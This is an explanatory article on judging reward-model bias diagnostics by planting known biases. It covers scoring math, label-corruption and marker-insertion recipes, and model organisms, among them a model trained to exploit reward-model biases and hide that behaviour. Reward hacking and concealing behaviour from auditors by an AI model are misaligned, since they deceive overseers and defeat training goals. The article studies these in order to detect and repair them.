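# Testing reward model bias diagnostics on deliberately planted biases

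## Reward models, their biases and what it means to plant one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to estimate how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is used because people would take far too long to score every response, but the language model also picks up the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model scores responses higher for being long or flattering, the language model's responses grow longer and more flattering, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

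Several research groups have published methods for finding which features of a response a given reward model wrongly favours. These diagnostics can miss real biases or report ones that don't exist. One way to check a diagnostic is to build a reward model with a bias the experimenters chose, called a planted bias, and see whether the diagnostic finds it. Researchers can then estimate, with less certainty, how well the same diagnostic would work on natural biases, the unwanted preferences that reward models acquire by accident in ordinary training.

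### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model usually contains no scores. It contains pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another model) preferred. The standard bridge from such choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It sets the probability that response A beats response B to

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

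Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gives the training loss that follows from this, which is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all pairs in the dataset. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

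The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 100 to every score would not change any probability, so a raw score of 4 has no meaning by itself. If the model is well calibrated, each extra point by which one response outscores another multiplies its odds of winning by about 2.7.

### How a polite phrase earns points

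*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) divides the features of a response into core features, which affect the preference, and spurious features, which do not. Preference data contains a spurious correlation when a spurious feature nevertheless tends to appear in the preferred response. This correlation may disappear once the model is in use.

Suppose that annotators care only about whether an answer is correct. Half of the responses come from a strong language model that often opens with "Good question", and half come from a weaker one that does not. In 100 pairs where exactly one response has the opener, that response wins 65 times. A reward model that based its scores only on the opener would minimize its loss by adding w points for it, where σ(w) = 0.65, so w = ln(65/35), or about 0.62. A reward model that judged correctness perfectly would not need the opener. Real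 reward models judge correctness imperfectly, and where they are unsure, the opener carries some information about which response won, so training gives it a positive weight. A wrong answer then scores higher with "Good question" in front of it than without, and a language model trained on those scores will learn to start every response with the phrase.

More data of the same kind does not fix this. Moya and colleagues study direct preference optimization, which applies the same logistic loss to a language model without a separate reward model, and they trace the problem to two mechanisms. The spurious feature can be more common among winners, or it can vary together with a core feature and become predictive for that reason. Both mechanisms are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so ten times as many pairs from the same two language models would only make the estimate of 0.62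 more precise.

The invented 65 is close to real figures. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time; for jargon the figure was 54.4%. For length, Wang and colleagues cite earlier counts in which the longer response won 56–63% of the time across open datasets. Reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a similar gap on pairs they had rewritten to exaggerate one of five features. On average, the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices.

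Not all of this is error. People in the same study also liked lists, and the reward models' preferences differed from theirs on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. Calling a reward model biased therefore means claiming both that its score responds to a feature and that it should not. The second claim is easy to justify for a planted bias, because experimenters can pick a feature that nobody has reason to reward.

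### Three families of diagnostic

A rewriting test changes one feature of a response, usually with a language model, and compares the scores of the two versions, called a counterfactual pair. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each response twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. It compares the two rewrites, so that both include the language model's incidental edits, such as fixed typos.

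A regression leaves the responses unchanged. It takes yes/no labels for a list of features and fits the scores as a weighted sum of those labels. Each coefficient estimates how many points are associated with one feature when the others stay the same. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used this method in *SEAL* to estimate that one open reward model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text.

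A discovery method needs no list of biases, because a language model reads scored responses and proposes them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) checks each proposal on rewritten pairs and generates variations of the best ones. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of such checks to train the model that proposes biases.

### Why an ordinary reward model cannot grade them

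Diagnostics can give different estimates of the same bias, and an ordinary reward model provides no way to tell which is right. Reber and colleagues compared their double rewriting with the simplest approach, which subtracts the average score of short responses from that of long ones. Across several leading reward models, the simple approach gave much larger effects for length, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of that approach. Their argument is good, since long and short responses differ in many other ways. But someone who distrusted the rewriting could say that it hid a real effect, and no one can check because the reward model's true preferences are unknown.

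Even the direction of a bias can differ between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems and measured how often each scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with the correct answer at about 170 words and then with it padded to about 480. An older model did much better when the correct answer was padded, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, did worse. So if a diagnostic reports that a reward model dislikes long responses, it could be detecting a real bias or it could be faulty.

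Researchers often resort to checking one diagnostic with another. He et al. count a proposed explanation as faithful if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Their trained explainers met both conditions for 38–48% of explanations, depending on the models involved. This result is useful, but the check is itself a rewriting test, so it is subject to the same errors, and it cannot count biases that the explainer never proposed. The discovery method of Wang et al. has the same limit. Of its 17 final candidates for one leading reward model, 10 held up statistically as features that the reward model favoured and a language model judge did not, but the total number of such features is unknown.

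Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the score from a language model judge as the sum of true quality, a bias term that mixes many biases together, and noise. The equation fits reward models just as well. No one observes true quality, so the bias can't be isolated. The researchers therefore add a term of their own, α × b, where b is 1 if the response shows a chosen feature and 0 if not, and α is a size that they set. They know the truth about this added term, but the original biases are still present and unknown.

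### Four measures and a worked example

To plant a bias in a reward model, an experimenter first picks a marker, usually a feature that a script can insert, remove and detect exactly. The experimenter then gives the reward model a preference for the marker, for example by corrupting preference labels so that responses with the marker win. The script can then add the marker to many responses, or remove it, and record the average change in score. This average, called the reference effect, serves as the true value of the marker's effect. Features with no effect on the score are called inert.

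Four measures compare a diagnostic's output with these known facts. The recovery rate is the share of planted biases that the diagnostic reports with the right feature and direction. Effect recovery is the estimated effect divided by the reference effect, so 1 is perfect and a negative value means the estimate has the wrong sign. The false-positive rate is the share of inert features that the diagnostic reports as biases. The false discovery proportion is the share of the diagnostic's reports that are false.

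The following table is invented. It describes a reward model with five planted biases. The diagnostic tests the five biased features and 20 inert ones, and reports any feature whose estimated effect is at least 0.20 points in either direction.

| Feature | Reference effect | Estimate | Reported? | Effect recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: opens with "Good question" | +1.00 | +0.80 | yes | 0.80 |
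| Planted: contains a numbered list | +0.80 | +0.60 | yes | 0.75 |
| Planted: closes with good wishes | +0.60 | +0.66 | yes | 1.10 |
| Planted: contains a semicolon | +0.40 | +0.10 | no | 0.25 |
| Planted: contains an ellipsis | −0.50 | +0.10 | no | −0.20 |
| Inert: names a city | 0 | +0.35 | yes | undefined |
| Inert: contains a quotation | 0 | −0.30 | yes | undefined |
| Inert: gives a date | 0 | +0.25 | yes | undefined |
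| Inert: 17 other features | 0 | −0.15 to +0.15 | no | undefined |

The recovery rate is 3/5, or 60%. Effect recovery averages 0.54 over the five planted biases. Averaging over only the three that the diagnostic reported would give 0.88, but this makes the diagnostic look better than it is, because biases with badly underestimated effects tend to go unreported and drop out of the average. The false-positive rate is 3/20, or 15%. Three of the diagnostic's six reports were false, so the false discovery proportion is 50%.

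The false-positive rate and the false discovery proportion describe the same three mistakes, but the false discovery proportion depends on how many inert features the experimenter included. With 200 inert features and the same 15% false-positive rate, there would be 30 false reports beside the three true ones, and the false discovery proportion would rise to 91%. It therefore does not carry over to a natural reward model, where the mix of real biases and inert features is unknown. The false-positive rate is a problem for discovery methods, because a method that generates its own candidates has no fixed list of inert features to divide by.

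The recovery rate also depends on the reporting threshold. Lowering it to 0.10 would catch the semicolon and raise the rate to 80%, but it would also falsely report that the reward model likes the ellipsis, and probably report several of the 17 inert features that now go unreported. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. The estimate is also imprecise because only five biases were planted, and a standard 95% confidence interval for recovering 3 of 5 extends from roughly 23% to 88%.

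A feature that the experimenters left alone may still affect the score, because the reward model's natural biases survive the planting. A report of that feature as a bias may therefore be correct. To check, experimenters can measure these features by script too, and they can compare the model with a clean twin, a reward model trained in the same way on the same data without the planted bias.

### Beliefs about reward models are something else

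A different line of experiments uses almost the same vocabulary. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it further to act on those descriptions and to hide this behavior. To rank its responses, they used a classifier that counted how many of the described biases each response exploited. They planted beliefs, and an objective built on them, in a language model, and the experiment included no trained reward model with those 52 preferences.

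In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a language model believed about a grader without changing any grader. They trained two copies of the model on documents that made opposite claims about which style of Python code a grader rewards, then measured how far each copy's code followed the claim it had learned. There is no ground truth for how much a real language model seeks a grader's approval, so they validated the measurement on models that they or others had trained to have a known disposition.

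Researchers call such deliberately built test subjects model organisms. The term covers both kinds, as well as collections like *AuditBench*, the 56 language models with implanted behaviours that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released. The two kinds differ in what an experimenter can measure. With a biased reward model, a script can insert the marker and record how much the score changes. There is no such number for a language model that holds beliefs about reward models, so an auditor has to question it, watch what it writes or examine its internal activity, and the model may have been trained to conceal those beliefs. Either the bias or the belief can occur without the other. A language model can be convinced that its reward model favours film recommendations when they have no effect on the score. A reward model can also have a strong bias that no language model learns, because,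 as Wang and colleagues note in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, the text that would earn the higher score may be too unlike anything the language model writes.

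## Three views of what a planted bias can show

Suppose a diagnostic finds four out of five planted biases in a test reward model. Researchers disagree about how much this result shows about the reward models that developers use. Some treat planted biases as the proper test, because researchers know the right answer only when the biases are planted. Others also plant behaviours in models, but argue that the result depends heavily on how the experimenters trained the model. A third group relies mainly on natural biases, checking, for example, whether a reward model improves once developers train away the biases that the diagnostic reported. The views overlap, and some researchers use both kinds of evidence in the same paper.

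### The case for known truth

A mathematical proof cannot replace a test with known answers. Reber and colleagues prove that their double rewriting gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. First, the language model's accidental edits must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, it must fix typos equally often when it adds the feature and when it removes it. Second, those edits must change the score by an amount that does not depend on the feature. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, which show only that the method can work. Checking whether it does work, they write, "requires knowing ground truth causal effects", so they ran tests in which the true effect should be close to zero.

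Planting can also show which biases a discovery method misses. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues measured this by shifting a reward model's scores by known amounts for chosen features and counting how often their method proposed the right feature. They conclude that the method probably missed no obvious and pervasive biases in the real reward model, but they doubt that it found every bias. It found biases for only 7 of 20 prompt topics. Even this modest conclusion extrapolates from planted biases to natural ones.

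This approach is older than reward model diagnostics. Researchers have long planted "shortcuts" in classifiers, which sort texts or images into categories, to test methods meant to explain the classifiers' decisions.

### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

A salience method scores each word in a text by how much it mattered to a classifier's decision. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) opens with four common salience methods applied to one classifier and one sentence from a film review. One method scored the word "eastwood" highest in the sentence, two scored it lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names to judge films would not know which method to trust.

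To find out which methods work, they invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the data, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and set the labels of those copies by one of three rules:

- Single token: "#0" in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

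The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that a classifier could not treat the tokens as a sign of an unusual text.

They then checked that the planting had worked. On test texts where only the rule predicted the label, every classifier trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The classifiers trained on the original data serve as clean twins here, because their results show that nothing else in the test texts predicts the label. The classifiers with the planted rule lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary texts.

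The researchers scored each salience method by the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted. They counted the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. The table gives the range of these scores over three datasets for an older recurrent network (LSTM) and BERT, a transformer. The gradient methods measure how much the output changes when each token's internal representation changes slightly. LIME hides random words and measures how the prediction changes.

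| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length (L2) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of components | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbations | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

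Gradient times input scored perfectly on single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but as low as 0.35 when the shortcut needed two tokens. The length of the gradient worked almost perfectly on BERT, but found only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length cut the BERT scores from about 0.99 to about 0.4. Another research group had found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to this implementation choice.

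It is hard to see how anyone could have learned this from ordinary classifiers, because all four methods produce plausible highlights on them. However, each result comes from a single training run, and all the shortcuts consist of invented tokens. Natural shortcuts can look quite different. The researchers give the example of a film review classifier that largely ignores the rest of the review once it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10", and they warn that other shortcuts might give different results.

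### When nobody names the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider people who, unlike Bastings and colleagues, don't know what to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, but the engineer has no reason to suspect this.

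They planted three signals in image classifiers: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In training, each signal appeared with only one category. To measure how much a model relied on a signal, they took images that the model put in other categories, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to the planted category. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal. The switching rate is similar to a reference effect, except that it counts changed decisions instead of points.

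One set of tests examined heatmaps, which are supposed to mark the pixels that mattered to the model. The researchers measured how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that marks only the planted signal. Scores of 0.5–0.7 count as moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 as high. For hand X-rays with a tag, heatmaps of spurious models scored 0.65–0.81, but heatmaps of normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46–0.61. For photographs of dogs, the two ranges were 0.71–0.88 and 0.73–0.81, so the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost equally well whether or not the model used it. Highlighting a tag that the model ignores corresponds to a false positive in reward model testing, and the researchers could detect it only because they had models they knew were clean.

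Another method, concept activation, lets a user name a concept and measures how much the model depends on it. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them by name. Otherwise, the results for the other concepts gave no sign that anything was wrong. It failed to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it by name.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating of the spurious model was 4. Among people who had not been warned about spurious signals, the median was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to clearly reject the model. Only people who had been warned and also saw concept activation results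 clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations might contain the information even if people can't see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models, and trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from. The classifier was right 71–89% of the time on models it had not seen, depending on the signal and the type of explanation. They also criticised the similarity measure. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, where a perfect heatmap scores 1.

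The criticism of the measure seems right, and it weakens the heatmap figures above more than it weakens the study with people. The reply is less helpful to the engineer with the X-rays, because Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was trained on many models with the same planted signal, so it was in effect given examples of what to look for. Similarly, a diagnostic for reward models can be good at testing a given list of features but poor at finding an unlisted bias.

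### Why the training recipe matters

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, accept planting behaviours in models but object to how researchers usually do it. Most experimenters check only that the model shows the intended behaviour. Training on a narrow set of examples can also damage the model, and researchers may learn little about deployed models from testing a damaged one. Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore want three kinds of check. The behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise. The model should keep its general knowledge and conversational ability. Its reasoning and internal activity on unrelated prompts should resemble those of the original model. In their experiments, these checks correlated with how well several tools recovered the planted behaviour, though they did not show that one causes the other.

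Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how the problem can arise. They studied 33 language models with planted properties, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They ran unrelated web text through each model and compared its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, with those of the same model before the planting. The average difference on the first few words pointed to the topic of the training data. When they added that difference to the cake model's activations while it answered an unrelated request, it wrote about cakes. An AI investigator given such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

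A method that reads activations could do well on a model with a planted bias by detecting traces of the planting, then fail on a natural bias that left no such traces. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the traces, and mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of them.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *The Model Organism Lottery* because they held the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to make 61 models. For each quirk, they tuned the training so that nearly all versions showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a common reference. Four ways of reading the models' internal activity still gave very different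 results from one version to the next, and no ordinary training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. The most realistic method, which changed part of the model's original preference data and repeated that stage of its training, often produced models that were harder to read. Teaching the quirk to a second model through the first one's outputs usually made it harder still to read.

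Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *AuditBench*, where models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. As Szablewski and colleagues point out, that comparison did not control for how strongly each version showed its behaviour, which may explain some of the difference.

All of these experiments used language models that write text, so their results may not fully carry over to reward models. The clearest problems concern methods that look inside the network. Rewriting tests and regressions use only scores, so telltale activations cannot help them. Corrupting labels in a full preference dataset and then training a reward model on it is also close to Szablewski and colleagues' realistic method. The objection therefore seems strongest for internal methods, and for reward models trained narrowly on the marker after their ordinary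 training.

It remains for the other diagnostics, though, because the experimenter still chooses the marker. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, a method that performed perfectly with a one-token marker performed poorly when the marker was two tokens.

### Judging diagnostics on natural biases

Developers want to find natural biases, so testing diagnostics on those is the most direct approach and avoids having to argue that the results carry over. Natural biases can also have a structure that a simple marker lacks. In their paper on automatic bias discovery, which also contains the test with shifted scores, Wang and colleagues rechecked formatting preferences that earlier researchers had documented. They found that turning text into a list added only 0.02 points to the score across a broad mix of prompts, but 2.30 points for prompts that asked for a how-to guide. A planted marker that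 earns the same bonus everywhere would not test whether a diagnostic can detect such a difference.

Rediscovering documented biases is a reasonable but weak first check. The earlier researchers had studied a different reward model, so a mismatch could have come from a real difference between the two models. The documented biases are also probably easier to find than average, since somebody has already found them.

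Unlike planting a bias, comparing a reward model's preferences with human judgement can show that people share a preference, as they did for lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. But researchers have to choose which features to ask people about, so the comparison doesn't reveal features that nobody has thought of.

The most practical evidence comes from using a diagnostic's findings to repair the reward model. He et al. used RewardExplainer to collect traits that a reward model seemed to favour without good reason, such as padding and overly assertive wording. They rewrote the worse response in each of a set of response pairs to include one of these traits, then trained the reward model to keep scoring it lower. For comparison, they trained the same reward models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows the results on RewardHackBench, which measures resistance to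 reward hacking (higher is better).

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Data targeting reported biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted data did best every time, but ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of the improvement. The targeted data made more of a difference on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where it raised RM-Mistral-7B from 69.0 to 74.5, compared with 70.1 for ordinary data. These results are decent evidence that the reported traits are useful, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because training on any superficial trait in the worse response might help. Testing that possibility would require a comparison with traits that RewardExplainer had not reported.

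He and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could be used to predict which of two responses the reward model preferred. Predictions based on the trained explainers' explanations were correct 82–92% of the time, compared with 75–79% for those based on explanations from GPT-4o, the general language model that supplied the explainers' first training examples. A correct prediction shows that an explanation fits that pair of responses, but a bias that plays no role in the sampled pairs would not affect the result.

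*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in language models that act as judges, which choose between two responses instead of scoring them. The method starts from seven known biases. A second language model, the teacher, rewrites the worse response in many pairs to exploit one of these biases. The judge explains its mistaken choices, and the teacher uses those explanations to propose new biases. To validate a proposed bias, the teacher writes it into the worse responses of JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. The bias counts as valid if the judge then makes more mistakes. This step changes the responses but not the judge, so it is not planting in the sense used here.

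BiasScope validated between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, and the average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points. Some rise was inevitable, since the average covers only biases that had already raised the error rate on the same questions. The validation rule is also lenient, because any increase in the error rate is enough. The judges started with error rates of 37–49%, so a rewrite that merely confused them would push those rates towards 50% and could be validated as a bias.

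Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations for the effect, corrected answers and added length. The rewriting rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, with the share of worse responses whose answer matched the better one's rising from 6.6% to 8.5%. Length is harder to rule out. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the rewritten responses back to their original length lowered it to 27.9%. The researchers emphasise that this is still above the original rate, but most of the increase had gone, and it is unclear whether that was because the responses were shorter or because the cut removed the biased text.

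They also tried to repair a Mistral judge. Training it on ordinary preference data raised its RewardBench error rate from 14.3% to 20.6%. Training it on data with the discovered biases written into the worse responses brought the error rate to 13.3%.

None of these checks can measure how many biases a method missed. Suppose a method reports ten biases and all ten are real. The method found 83% of the biases if the model has 12, and 10% if the model has 100. The add-and-remove tests would give the same results in both cases, and repair could look equally successful if the benchmark contained only the biases the method had found.

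BiasScope's results suggest that the number of missed biases can be large. It validated 29 biases in the Llama judge with its usual teacher, but only 19 and 9 with two other teachers. In a separate experiment, using all of a dataset instead of a quarter raised the count for the Mistral judge from 12 to 27. Lai and colleagues report that the count levels off after a few rounds, but this may only mean that one teacher stopped finding new biases on one dataset.

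### Where the views part

The disagreement is about four questions. One is whether experimenters know the effect they planted. Bastings and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their models used the planted signals. Testing a diagnostic on a reward model also requires knowing the size of the effect, because the diagnostic estimates how many points a feature is worth. If the marker's effect varies between prompts, or if planting it also changed the model's other preferences, a diagnostic's estimate could differ from the reference effect and still be correct.

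Planted tests can also check whether diagnostics recover a known effect for more than one kind of marker. Supporters of these tests can treat variation between markers as a useful finding about the diagnostic. People who worry about how the model was made see the same variation as a reason not to trust a recovery rate from a single marker.

Researchers also need to know how often diagnostics report biases that a model doesn't have. The best way to find out is to run the diagnostics on clean models, as the heatmaps of tags that the model ignored showed. Repairing the reported biases is a poor test, because training a reward model not to favour something it never favoured probably does little harm. Repair could therefore improve the model even if half of the reported biases were false.

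The hardest question is whether success on planted biases carries over to natural ones. Testing several diagnostics on both kinds of bias would help show whether the same diagnostics perform best on each. If they did, planted biases would be an easy way to choose between diagnostics, even if the recovery rates overstated how well the diagnostics find natural biases. If the ranking changed, a high score on planted biases would be a poor reason to trust a diagnostic on a reward model in actual use.

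## How biases are planted and how well their true size is known

To grade a diagnostic, experimenters need to know how many points the marker adds to the reward model's score. They can predict this from how they altered the training data, or measure the reference effect on the finished reward model. The prediction helps them choose a design, but it rests on assumptions that often fail in real training, so they still need the measurement.

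The prediction is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their scores, so one unit of log-odds is one point. Take a pair in which exactly one response has the marker, and let q be the quality advantage of that response, negative if it is the worse of the two. Without planting, its log-odds of winning are q. Experimenters use four recipes to add something to q:

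| Recipe | What the experimenters change | Log-odds added to the marked response |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant α to the score when the marker is present | Output of a finished reward model | α |
| Insert the marker into the chosen response with probability p, otherwise into the rejected one | Text of the responses | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| Override a share r of labels so that the marked response wins | Labels | ln(1 + r / ((1 − r)σ(q))) |
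| Keep a share a of the pairs that the marked response won and a share b of those it lost | Which pairs enter the data | ln(a / b) |

Only the label override adds an amount that depends on q.

### Adding a constant to the score

This recipe needs no training. A script checks each response for the marker and, if the marker is present, adds α points to the reward model's score. With α = 1.39, a marked response that would have won half of its comparisons wins 80%. Wang and colleagues used this recipe to check their discovery method.

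The experimenters know α exactly, but the marker's total effect may differ from α because the original reward model may already respond to the marker. Wang and colleagues estimated that emojis lower the scores given by Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, by 2.20 points on a broad mix of prompts. Planting a 1-point bonus for emojis would still leave a penalty of about 1.20 points, so a diagnostic would be correct to report a penalty rather than the planted bonus. Experimenters can avoid this confusion by choosing a marker whose natural effect is close to zero, or by measuring the natural effect first and adding it to α.

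The bonus is also applied outside the network, so it doesn't affect the network's activations or training data, and methods that examine those can't detect it. This recipe can therefore only test diagnostics that work from scores.

### Inserting the marker mostly into chosen responses

One way to plant a bias is to insert a marker into labelled pairs without changing the labels. For each pair, a script inserts the marker into the chosen response with probability p and into the rejected response otherwise. The experimenters then train a reward model on the altered pairs in the usual way.

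Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose response A has the marker and response B does not. Before accounting for the marker, the odds that A won are e^q. The script marks A with probability p if A won and 1 − p if A lost. Given the marker, the odds that A won are therefore e^q × p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are q + ln(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.8, the marker adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds.

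This amount is the same for every quality gap because the script uses only the label. A reward model can therefore fit the data exactly by scoring quality as before and adding 1.39 points for the marker. By the same formula, a 60/40 split adds 0.41 points, a 90/10 split adds 2.20, and a 50/50 split adds nothing.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and admits to being unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen response with 80% probability and the rejected response with 20% probability.

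A reward model trained on these examples might not add 1.39 points for the phrase. One reason is that the calculation assumes exactly one response in each pair has the phrase. If a script decided separately for each response whether to include it, the phrase would appear only in the chosen response in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 4%. The added log-odds would then be ln 16, or 2.77, so two percentages are not enough to describe a planted bias.

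The calculation also matters less if the reward model can predict the labels without the marker phrase. If the chosen response always has the correct answer and the reward model always recognises it, q is already very large, and another 1.39 points hardly reduces the training loss. The phrase's weight then depends on whether the network learns the phrase or correctness first.

The user is right in every example, so the phrase "Yes, you are right" is always true. A reward model could favour it for being true, and the experimenters would then count that reasonable preference as part of the planted bias. An arbitrary marker such as a semicolon would avoid this problem.

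Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy rather than a diagnostic. During reward model training, they penalised differences between the score distributions of responses with and without the phrase. The unconditional version of the penalty compared all responses together, while the conditional version compared chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones. They then trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. The figure was 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one, averaged over three reinforcement learning runs.

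The conditional version may have done better because it can avoid penalizing score differences that reflect real quality. The phrase appears mostly in chosen responses, so a reward model that scored responses only on quality would still give those with the phrase higher scores on average, and the unconditional version would penalize that difference.

It is hard to tell from this improvement how much the reward model changed, though. Before reinforcement learning, the language model had trained on the chosen responses, most of which contained the phrase, so it already tended to use the phrase. Requiring all 50 responses to contain the phrase also makes the measure very sensitive to small changes. The published 19.78% fits any share of responses containing the phrase from about 20% to about 97%. The share would be about 20% if the language model always used the phrase on some prompts and never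 on the others, and about 97% if it used the phrase with the same probability on every prompt.

A marker can also vary in amount. Moya and colleagues started from pairs in which the safe response always wins, and inserted different numbers of one emoji into the two responses. The safe response usually got more emojis in training and fewer in the test. They too were testing a remedy, which adds ties, or pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the emojis, and lets each response win equally often. With 500 ties, the language model picked the safe response in 68.4% of test pairs when the ties were those on which it had shown the strongest preference, and in 59.3% when they were random. A diagnostic tested on this kind of marker needs a reference effect for each number of emojis, since the first emoji may have a larger effect than the fifth.

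### A planted bias that depends on the prompt

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, reused the phrase "Yes, you are right." in a different design. The user suggests the correct answer in some prompts and a wrong one in others, and the preferred response gives the correct answer in both cases. They added the phrase to the preferred response with probability 0.8 when the user's suggestion was correct, and to the rejected response with probability 0.2 when it was wrong.

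If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 80% of the responses with the phrase are preferred ones, so a reward model that did not use the user's suggestion would learn the same ln 4 as before. But responses with the phrase are always preferred on one kind of prompt and always rejected on the other. A reward model that could distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones would learn to reward agreement when it is correct and punish it otherwise, which is hardly a bias.

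The trained reward model could fall anywhere between these two extremes. Suppose it adds 3 points for the phrase when the user is right and subtracts 1 when the user is wrong. The average reference effect is +1, which is wrong for both kinds of prompt. A diagnostic that used only prompts with correct suggestions would measure +3 and appear to overestimate the bias threefold. Experimenters using this kind of design have to measure the reference effect separately for each kind of prompt.

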